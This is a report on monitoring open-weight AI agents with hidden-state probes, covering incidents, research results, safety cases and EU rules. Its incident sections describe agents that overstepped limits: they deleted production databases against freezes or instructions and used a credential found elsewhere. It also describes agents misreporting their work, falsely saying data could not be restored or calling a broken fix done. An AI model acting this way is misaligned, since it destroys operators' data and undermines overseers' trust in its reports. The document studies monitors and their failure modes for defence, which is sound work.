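In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he was able to restore it. Fortune's report doesn't name the model.

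A simple restriction on the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss. The agent was doing development work with access to the production database. Replit afterwards began separating development and production databases automatically, which would have limited the same mistake to deleting test data. The freeze didn't help because it was an instruction that the agent could ignore.

The second case dates from April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, gave an AI agent a routine task in its test environment. The agent worked in the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for another one and found an access token in an unrelated file. According to Notebookcheck, the token was meant for managing web domains but allowed any operation. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that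 held the production database. The whole episode took nine seconds. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for one.

Two external controls, limited tokens and delayed deletion, would have helped. The cloud provider, Railway, already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but its employee Abdelwahab acknowledged in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which kind to choose. Railway also let customers undo a deletion made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions made through its API took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both.

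The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

Neither customer could have used a probe, because PocketOS was using a closed model and Lemkin was using an agent that Replit ran. But would a probe have raised an alarm if the same thing had happened with an open-weight model?

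The best-tested candidate is the probe that Fayyazi and colleagues built for actions that exceed an agent's authority. They interpret it as detecting whether the model treats an action as unauthorised. It might have worked at PocketOS, where the agent violated a clear instruction and used a credential from elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues saw similar behaviour in open-weight models. They planted an administrator's password in a database table, and agents with narrow permissions used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it came across the password. Those trials would be a good test for the probe, but nobody read the models' hidden states in them.

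The Replit case is less clear. The agent later said that it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions, which suggests that a probe for unauthorised actions could have fired. But agents often misreport what they did. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the agent fixes a bug and then runs the project's tests, which recreate a table in the production database. Current models wiped the data in about half of these runs, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database. Running tests after a fix is normal work, so such a probe would have little to detect.

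Most of the known harm resembles this second version. Wang and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents that caused real harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, the hidden-instruction attacks that AgentDojo tests. The catalogue also includes 89 demonstrations by researchers, of which 76 were prompt injections, and several of the agent probes detect this kind of attack. Public reports may undercount attacks because some go unnoticed, but a probe trained only on injections would have been irrelevant to nearly all of these 72 incidents.

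Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents recognised the danger. They had a language model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In none of them did the agent's own text name the hazard, although in 64 a tool result had shown it before the agent acted. In those 64 runs, the hidden states might contain some trace of the hazard that the text lacks. Such a trace would be the most valuable thing a probe could find, but the studies of tool-call probes described so far have not tested for it. Where the hazard never appeared in the agent's input, a probe could at best detect that the action was of a risky kind.

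### The argument for adding a probe

An operator has good reason to add an internal signal if five things are true:

1. Some bad calls get past the external controls.
2. A check that reads only text can't catch them as cheaply.
3. The operator can read the model's hidden states.
4. There are enough labelled cases to train and test a probe.
5. Acting on the alarm improves the outcome.

Some bad calls get past external controls, as the row deletions and the adaptive variants show. These controls also can't catch a call that the agent should have made but didn't, because there is no call to check. Catching these omissions may be the best use for an internal signal, and Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe flagged about three quarters of them in recorded runs. When the firm can predict that a call will be needed, though, it could have the harness make the call, for example by fetching the order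 before the agent discusses any refund.

The claim about text is weaker, because it depends on which text check the probe replaces. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe was about as accurate overall as a language model reading the agent's reasoning. That language model processed about 4,000 tokens for each action and needed 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, while the probe's share was negligible. But the same researchers also trained a small text classifier, which is cheap too, and the comparison with it depended on the task:

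| Unauthorised actions compared with | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| The same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

The figures are AUROCs. The second row is closer to the appliance firm's problem, since the firm has to tell a wrongful refund from a proper one. In that row, the text classifier did better than the probe, which the researchers attribute to the permission being stated in the text.

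Some evidence does favor hidden states over the agent's text. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) probes GPT-OSS 20B for the moment when an agent that has been recruited into wrongdoing gives in. On the study's development data, two language models that read the agent's reasoning for the same call scored 0.60 and 0.36, far below the probe. These were weak baselines, since neither was trained on the task and 0.36 is worse than guessing. Fayyazi and colleagues also found an advantage for hidden states when they told agents not to mention permissions in their written reasoning. In that condition, a probe predicted false final reports with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language model. A trained text classifier scored 0.78, which was not clearly different from the probe.

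Some mistakes can be detected without a model. *StateMirror* checks a coding agent's call against the workspace, for example to see whether a file named in the call exists. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while language-model judges took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds. A probe can only estimate whether the model has invented a file name, so operators should check directly when they can.

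### Reading hidden states on a live server

Model hosts don't usually expose hidden states, so an operator may have to choose between renting a stronger model and running a smaller one with a probe on its own server. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this choice matters less than the environment the agent works in. Differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained 2%. Limiting what an agent's credentials allow is therefore a better first step than changing the model.

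Running the model oneself doesn't solve everything, because serving software discards hidden states as it goes. The serving program vLLM can now save them, as Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains, but the feature's main purpose is training small "draft" models that speed up generation. It writes the states to a file, whose location the server includes in its reply. For Qwen3-8B, a prompt of about 8,000 tokens takes up 268 megabytes at four layers:

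8,192 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 268 million bytes.

The problem is mainly that the feature saves activations for every token of the prompt, while most probes need far less. The last token's activations at one layer take up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes.

It also saves only the prompt, which is enough for a probe that reads the state before the model replies but not for one that reads the end of a finished call. The operator could work around this by sending the conversation and the proposed call back to the server as a new prompt, which would add one request per call.

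A plug-in from IBM, which Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *vLLM Hook v1*, is better suited to monitoring. It can both copy and change hidden states while vLLM runs, with what they call a small overhead. One of its examples is a tool-call monitor, which reads the last prompt token and estimates the probability that the next action follows an injected instruction. The plug-in saves an operator from writing the code for this from scratch, but the operator still has to supply a probe and a threshold that work for its own agent.

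Careless engineering can make monitoring slow a server severely. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) added continuous measurements of the model's attention memory to a server running Qwen2.5-7B, and the simplest version cut throughput by 52.8%. That figure is not an estimate of how much a probe would slow the server, because these measurements were more demanding than a linear probe on one token, and Gao measured almost no delay from copying hidden states.

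To reduce this overhead, the researchers set the software to measure only one call in 64. The overhead disappeared, but so did all the measurements. To save time, the server records a sequence of operations on the graphics processor and then replays it without running the surrounding Python code. The instruction to sample one call in 64 ran only during the recording, so the replayed sequence contained no measurements. A safety monitor could fail in the same way, and operators could mistake its low overhead and lack of alarms for normal operation. The appliance firm should regularly run a test conversation that is known to set off the alarm.

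### Labels and responses for a small team

Labelled cases are often harder to get than hidden states. The appliance firm can label past refunds by comparing them with its policy, but a small company whose agent manages servers may never have had a destructive call. Waiting for enough of them to train a probe would mean accepting serious damage, such as deleted databases.

Simulated cases can fill part of the gap. Fayyazi and colleagues adapted their probe to AgentDojo with only 29 tasks, although software could label every run in that benchmark. The simulations from Wang and colleagues may be more useful for accidents. They are public, most come with a version that lacks only the hazard, and running the full set on a model costs between $0.54 and $47. With the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a third of the runs that contained the hazard, roughly 100, ended in harm. An operator could save the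 hidden states from such runs and train a probe on them. But the 100 runs come from far fewer separate incidents, and a probe trained on other companies' accidents might not work on the operator's own system.

A team with a working alarm still needs a useful response to it. Wang and colleagues tested warnings on simulations where the models usually caused harm. When a note after each tool result named both the hazard and its consequence, such as tests that delete the production database, all five models caused harm less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 1 run in 40, but some models still did in as many as 62% of runs. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

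A probe's alarm is closer to the second kind of note. It gives the agent a score but doesn't include the fact that this database is also the live one. If the operator's software has enough information to write that specific warning, it can probably do so without a probe. Some models also proceed despite good warnings. In 22 of the 49 harmful DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that the researchers examined closely, the model still took the harmful step after a warning placed directly before it. This is another reason to hold irreversible calls for an approver.

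A small team should usually spend its first weeks on credentials, backups and a delay on deletions. These measures need no labelled data and also protect against employees' mistakes.

### Six settings compared

The strength of the case for an internal signal depends on what the agent can do and who is available to check it. No study has directly compared the six settings in the table, so the judgements there are based on the evidence above.

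| Setting | Costliest wrong call | Costliest missed call | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank operations | Sending a large payment to a fraudster | Failing to freeze an account during a theft | Useful |
| Hospital records and ordering | Ordering a drug for the wrong patient | Failing to check for an allergy | Useful for open-ended questions |
| Customer refunds and bookings | Cancelling a trip that can't be rebooked | Confirming a booking without making it | Mostly superfluous |
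| Coding and cloud administration | Deleting production data and its backups | Failing to check which system a command will affect | Useful, after narrower access |
| Offline or on-device agents | Deleting the user's only copy of a file | Failing to send an urgent message | Closest to needed |
| Industrial control | Starting a machine while someone is inside it | Failing to shut down overheating equipment | Superfluous for safety |

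Banks have shown interest in open models. *Models for nothing*, by Mousavizadeh and Ayles, reports that Meta is building NatWest a set of smaller, cheaper models based on open ones, and that JPMorganChase plans to use open source "where appropriate". Evident's *Why cheap AI ain't cheap* reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen to pick out important details, and that open models leave more of the data and security work to the institution. These plans are still far from an agent that sends payments.

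If a bank let an agent make payments, payment limits and a second approver should handle the largest transfers. A probe could help decide which of the many smaller actions a reviewer should check. Banks are better placed than most organizations to use a probe, because they can run their own servers and already employ people to investigate alarms. They also have many records of fraud, although a customer's fraudulent payment differs from an agent's mistaken one.

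**In a hospital**, an order for the wrong patient can have a valid drug and a normal dose, so it would pass checks on the tool call's arguments. The main safeguard is the doctor who signs the order, and a probe with a moderate miss rate can't replace the doctor. A probe seems more useful for catching missed lookups. For example, a nurse might ask whether a patient has ever reacted badly to anaesthetic, and the agent might answer from the current page without opening older records. A false alarm here leads only to an unnecessary search, which is much less harmful than missing a past reaction. Allergy checks before a prescription shouldn't depend on a probe, because the software can run one every time.

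**Refunds and bookings** have less need of a probe, because the firm's own records hold most of the facts needed to judge whether a call is right. The harness can compare a refund with the order and check that a booking exists before sending the confirmation. Only 5 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues classified were in customer-facing agents. The low count may partly reflect what people report, since mistakes like a wrongly cancelled hotel room rarely make the news.

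The appliance firm might still try a probe on replies that don't involve a tool call. It has thousands of past conversations, and it can label them with little effort by checking what the agent told customers about their orders against the records.

**Coding and cloud agents** accounted for 69 of the 199 incidents, partly because a shell command can do almost anything, so typed arguments offer little protection. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6, had deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had turned off both the sandbox and automatic review. The model tried to create a temporary home directory by changing the setting that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the real one by mistake. A sandbox would have contained this error,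 which a probe for unauthorised actions would probably have missed.

Open-weight models already run agents of this kind, at least in research. *Agents of Chaos* examined agents with real tools and persistent memory, built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. According to The Decoder, some ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. One agent, asked to delete a confidential email, destroyed its own mail client and reported the problem as fixed.

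A probe is more useful when the agent's job requires broad access, such as repairing a failing system at night. Narrow credentials would prevent the repair, and waking an engineer to approve every command would leave little reason to use an agent. A probe could select a few commands for the engineer to approve, if the operator had already made deletions reversible.

**An agent on a phone or an offline laptop** has few alternatives to an internal signal. The device may lack the memory for a second language model or a connection to a hosted one, and the user may be the only reviewer. A text monitor's memory and compute requirements matter most in this setting. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe took about 100,000 operations or fewer per action, compared with trillions for the agent's own turn, so it would fit on any device that can run the agent.

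The obstacle is a lack of evidence that a probe would work on such a device. The developer would have to train the probe before shipping it with the model, then rely on it for users whose files and habits were not in its training data. Private data would stay on the device, so the developer might not learn how often the alarm was wrong. Fayyazi and colleagues tested models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones to run. Until someone tests a probe under these conditions, a recycle bin and a confirmation before sending anything are safer choices.

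**In industrial control**, a wrong call can injure someone within seconds. Factories already use interlocks, separate mechanisms that cut the power when a guard is open or a temperature is too high, regardless of what the control software commands. An interlock covers both serious errors in the table, because it can block a dangerous start and force a shutdown that the agent failed to request. If a plant would be unsafe without a probe on its agent, the agent should not control the machinery. A probe could still help with advisory work, for example by flagging maintenance advice the agent gave without checking the sensor readings.

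## The evidence an operator needs before relying on a monitor

Suppose the appliance firm's probe catches half of the wrongful refunds in a test. Before the firm relies on it, someone should write down why a probe that catches half, together with the other controls, makes the agent safe enough to pay refunds. Engineers call this kind of structured argument an assurance case, and AI researchers often call it a safety case.

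*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a common notation for safety cases. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence is the data or calculations that support the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. A defeater is something that, if true, would make the evidence insufficient.

### A case for large refunds

The firm might claim that the agent issues, on average, at most one wrongful refund above $200 per 20,000 customer tasks. The table sets out the argument with invented numbers.

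| Step | Rests on | Wrongful refunds left per 10,000 tasks | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests few wrongful refunds above $200 | The model | 40 | A new type of fraud makes them more common |
| The harness rejects those that conflict with the firm's records | Permissions | 4 | The records are out of date |
| An employee reviews each remaining refund | Permissions | 1 | The employee gets used to approving everything |
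| A second employee investigates if the probe raises an alarm | The probe | 0.5 | The probe misses the same refunds as the first employee |

Most of the safety in this example comes from the permissions. Without the probe, one wrongful refund per 10,000 tasks would get through, so the firm could still make its claim with 10,000 in place of 20,000. If it kept the probe but dropped the record checks and the first review, 20 per 10,000 would get through.

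The last step is also the easiest to get wrong. The probe has to catch half of the wrongful refunds that got past the records and the first employee, and these may be unusually hard to detect. A probe that catches half of all wrongful refunds in a test could still miss all of these, in which case removing it would let no more wrongful refunds through.

Testing the whole claim directly would take about two months at 1,000 tasks a day, because the firm would need at least 60,000 or so tasks without a single wrongful large refund to be 95% confident. Someone would also have to check every large refund afterwards. It's quicker to test each step with simulated cases. If the probe flags 50 of 100 hard cases, its true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which puts the rate of wrongful large refunds between one in 16,700 tasks and one in 25,000. A cautious firm would assume the 40% catch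 rate and claim only one in 16,700. The claim also leaves out smaller refunds, so a hundred wrongful payments of $150 wouldn't violate it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an audit that finds three wrongful refunds in a week. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as wrong labels in the probe's test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the firm might test the probe in September and then fine-tune the model in October.

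More evidence can't resolve every defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example that continued use of agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The paper also notes that many of its defeaters would be fatal if its case relied only on the model being unable to do harm, but they matter less because the case relies heavily on control mechanisms. The same reasoning favours basing the refund case mostly on permissions.

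### One exact combination

The refund case holds only for the combination of weights, numerical precision, harness, tool list and language that the firm tested. A change to any of these can change the model's hidden state, and with it the probe's score. The weights and precision determine how the model computes the hidden state, and the harness, tools and language determine the text it computes the state from.

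Even small changes to the harness can make a monitor less accurate. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor for deployed agents that raised false alerts when the harness inserted routine notifications into the conversation. Filtering out the notifications reduced false alerts by an estimated 80%. That monitor reads text, but the notifications would also change the hidden states that a probe reads.

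Tools can change without the operator doing anything. *ProbeID* (2026) rechecked tools from a public registry after 69 and 77 days and found seven whose behaviour had drifted. In one case the pinned version number had not changed, so comparing version numbers can miss such drift.

Results across languages are mixed. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), probes for injected instructions still had an AUROC of 0.98 on Turkish translations. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), a steering vector worked less well in a new language the more the model's hidden states for that language differed from those for the original language.

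### Old probes on new weights

Operators routinely compress open-weight models to save memory, fine-tune them on their own data, and replace them with newer releases. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models and tested the same probes again. The 2,520 tests covered four kinds of monitor, six layers and twelve updates. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

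| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression alone (quantisation) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed model (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on the probe's task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for telling unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones in XSTest, a public dataset.

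Two other studies also used XSTest, with different results. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) moved probes from four base models to versions trained for chat or on another model's reasoning, and the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, and the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Tsatsos selected the best layer and Bakker and Louizos averaged over six. An operator can't assume that a probe will still work after further training just because a similar one did.

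Bakker and Louizos also tested a sturdier design, which describes each case by its angles to a fixed set of example prompts. It lost at most 0.042 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.012 on the larger one. But when they moved such probes to GPT-OSS 20B to predict whether its mathematical solutions would be correct, the AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model.

### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

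A stable AUROC doesn't show that an alarm threshold still works. Suppose a threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms because no sound call scores above 0.6. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a sound call that scored 0.6 now scores 0.7 and sets off the alarm.

Real model updates can change a monitor's false-alarm rate substantially while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these tests.

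An AUROC check would therefore have missed the problem. In a larger set of tests across layers, it detected only 1.9% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate from the scores of stored harmless prompts detected 91.8% of those cases and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases.

Resetting the probe's threshold using harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. The reset needs no new labels, but it doesn't show how many harmful cases the probe still catches.

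When the ranking gets worse, retraining usually helps, because the new model tends to still encode the information in a different direction. Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the loss or exceeding an AUROC of 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports success with a similar map in nine out of nine cases.

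An operator who uses the map still has to reset the threshold afterwards. With one version of the map, Shire and Kim found that false-alarm rates were off by more than a factor of 1.5, in one direction or the other, in every unit they tested.

Tool-call probes may be more fragile than these results suggest. The studies mostly tested probes that classify a prompt, whereas a tool-call probe has to predict the model's own behaviour. In Duan's experiments, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 on average, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Alpman and Altun moved probes between models and found that they transferred well for properties of the prompt. But when one kind of probe had to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions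 and also found that probes transferred only partly at the token where the model forms its answer, which is the token many tool-call probes read.

### Steering vectors after an update

Compressing a model seems to do little harm to steering. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built steering vectors for four models at full precision and in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The compressed models' vectors had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.998 with the full-precision vectors. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering against toxic text still worked in both formats in two models.

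The model may still get worse for other reasons. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, 4-bit compression reduced one Mistral model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. An operator who tested only the steering vector would miss this loss. Compression could also make the agent's tool calls worse.

Fine-tuning is less predictable. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models, to reduce refusals or to shorten answers, and then trained the models further on ordinary data. Training on example replies removed 69% of the effect on refusals, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. Training with a reward model removed 2%. The edit to the weights was almost intact in both cases, so inspecting the weights would not have shown an operator that refusals had returned.

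Vectors also become less effective when an operator moves them between versions of a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors from chat or mathematics versions gave base models 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave.

### When to test again

Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after compression. For the appliance firm's agent, a fuller routine might look like this:

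| Change | What the firm tests again |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | The threshold, the catch rate, and how often the agent requests wrongful refunds |
| Compression or new serving software | The threshold, and the catch rate on a smaller sample |
| Edited prompt, format rules or tool list | The threshold and the catch rate |
| New language or type of customer | The threshold and the catch rate on the new cases |
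| No known change | The threshold every month, and a known alarm every day |

The first and easiest test is to run 300 stored harmless conversations through the new set-up and count the alarms. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three alarms, and a 15% rate would produce about 45. The conversations have to resemble the firm's current traffic. When Alpman and Altun used harmless prompts from a different source to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 31%.

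Next, the firm needs examples of wrongful refunds that nobody used to train the probe or set its threshold. It should reserve some of them for major updates, because a team that tests on the same cases every month will gradually tune the monitor to them. The new model should handle the same simulated customers from the start, not only replay old conversations, which contain the old model's replies.

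Until these tests are complete, the monitor should abstain by reporting that it has no valid score. It should also abstain if a conversation is in an untested language or much longer than the test conversations, or if the server doesn't return a hidden state. If the harness treated a missing score as a low one, tool calls would go through unchecked without anyone noticing. The harness can let a help-page search continue without a score, but it should hold a refund for both employees.

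For each decision, the log should record the versions of the model, harness, tool list and probe, the numerical precision, the score, the threshold, and what the software did. Later, someone should add whether the refund was correct. These records take up little space and let an investigator tell whether the probe missed a bad refund or a reviewer ignored its alarm.

### Storing hidden states

Logging the hidden states themselves takes far more space. For Qwen3-8B, the states of one token at every layer take up

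36 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 294,912 bytes,

or about 2.4 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. A thousand such conversations a day would produce 2.4 terabytes. Keeping only the 8 kilobytes that the probe reads for each call would take about 30 gigabytes a year, at ten calls per conversation.

The firm often doesn't need to store hidden states. If it keeps the full text, the exact version of the model and a record of any steering, it can recompute them, with small numerical differences, when it investigates a failure.

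Storing hidden states also raises a privacy problem, because the model computes them from customers' messages. Duan's probes for personal information had a median AUROC of 0.85 before any update, so the states at least partly reveal whether a message contains such information. The firm should give the stored states the same access limits and deletion dates as the conversations. Replacing a customer's name with a code in the text log would not change what the stored states reveal.

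Deletion makes revalidation harder because the firm loses its harmless conversations and labelled refunds. Alpman and Altun studied this situation by moving probes to a new model using 600 neutral sentences and no labels. The probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three tests of prompt properties. But choosing the threshold still required harmless cases from the right setting, and they recommend ordinary retraining when the original texts are available. The appliance firm could write simulated conversations that contain no customer data, then check whether its real traffic produces similar scores.

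### Who should run the tests

A model's developer could publish probes with the weights. A linear probe for a model the size of Qwen3-8B takes up only about 16 kilobytes. The developer would also need to state the layer, the token position, the prompt format and the precision, and include the test cases. A published threshold would be much less useful, because each operator has to set its own.

Developers publish some tools for reading hidden states. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Both convert hidden states into features, but neither comes with a tested alarm for bad tool calls.

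A release can easily miss what operators need. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base versions, while most operators deploy instruction-trained models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of this gap with autoencoders for the instruction-trained Qwen3 models. Qwen-Scope also excludes unusually large hidden states without giving the exact cut-off, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, so other teams can't reproduce the processing exactly.

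Publishing a probe also carries a risk. Both Shire and Kim and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that probes can become much less reliable when a model is trained against them or an attacker targets them. The operator therefore has reason to keep its own test cases private and the permissions in place.

The developer can't test the refund case, because it doesn't know the firm's prompt, tools or customers. The firm has to run the test itself, but it has an interest in the monitor passing. An independent tester would help most where a wrong call could do serious harm, as in a bank or a hospital. Open weights make independent testing easier, since the tester can run the same model without the developer's permission. The tester would still need the operator's harness and tool list, and should write its own sealed cases. For a small shop with a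 $200 approval limit, a colleague who didn't build the monitor may be enough.

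## Who answers for a monitored open-weight agent

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in 2024 and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$800.

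A tribunal would probably treat the appliance firm the same way if its agent promised a refund and the firm then refused to pay. The customer deals with the operator, so the operator is usually held responsible first. But the operator didn't train the model and may not run the server, so some mistakes start with other companies that the customer doesn't know about.

### Five parties

| Party | Example | What it controls | What it doesn't control |
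|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba, which trained Qwen3 | Training, documentation and licence | What anyone does with a downloaded copy |
| Fine-tuner | A consultancy that trains Qwen3 on refund conversations | The changed weights | The operator's prompt and customers |
| Host | A company that rents out servers running the model | Access to hidden states, and which version runs | The operator's tools and permissions |
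| Harness maker | A seller of agent software | Whether a call waits for a probe's score | The credentials the operator supplies |
| Operator | The appliance firm | Tools, limits, thresholds and reviewers | How the developer trained the model |

One company can fill several of these roles. The appliance firm runs Qwen3 on its own server with its own harness, so the developer is the only role filled by another company.

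When the roles are separate, a monitor depends on several companies. The host has to supply the hidden state, the harness has to hold the call until the score arrives, and the operator has to provide test cases and someone to review alarms. If the host changes the model's numerical precision without telling the operator, the operator's threshold may stop working. Their contract should therefore require the host to give notice of such changes.

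### Why nobody can recall a model

A company that serves a closed model can replace it on its own machines, but a developer of open weights can't replace the copies that others have downloaded, which run without contacting the developer. If Alibaba deleted Qwen3 from Hugging Face and published a safer version, the appliance firm's copy would run as before. Alibaba couldn't withdraw permission to use it either, because it released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms.

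A probe is even easier to lose than a model because it is a small separate file, connected to the tool calls by a few lines in the harness. If an operator deletes those lines, the agent keeps all its abilities but is no longer monitored. Safeguards trained into the weights are copied along with the model, though further training can weaken them.

Publishing a probe with the weights would therefore help a shop that wants to avoid mistakes, but it would not stop a fraudster who downloads the same model to write scam emails.

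EU lawmakers have accepted this limit in one area. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. From December 2, 2026, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have adequate safeguards and correct misuse that comes to light. But the corrections only have to be reasonable for that system, and according to the regulation's preamble, this depends on how the provider released it, for example as open source. The preamble suggests following up reports of misuse only for providers that keep effective control of the system, for instance through a website. This passage concerns only the one prohibition, but any rule requiring developers to fix a released model would face the same difficulty.

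### Which agents the EU's high-risk rules cover

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. Downloaded weights are a model, and they become part of a system when someone adds the software that lets people use them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the duties for the model, and whoever builds it into a system takes on the duties for that system.

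Under the Act, a system's provider is the company responsible for building it, and a deployer is a company that uses a system in its work. The appliance firm is both because it built an agent for its own use under its own name.

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A refund agent falls outside these areas, but an agent that ranks job applicants falls under employment, even if it runs on the same model and has fewer tools.

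This classification depends little on how much damage a tool call can do. The agents that deleted production databases at Replit and PocketOS were writing and maintaining software, a use that is not on the list.

A harness maker's advertising can also make its system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions isn't enough if the sales material shows the agent screening applicants. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts even in their final form.

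The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules:

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

Industrial machinery now follows a separate route. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements for AI to the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2, 2028.

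Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the requirements for high-risk systems were excessive from the start and that the amendments only postponed them. The delay also gives operators a reason to avoid safety improvements. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company might hesitate to add a monitor or move to a safer model, in case a regulator considers that a significant change.

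### What the developer of an open model owes

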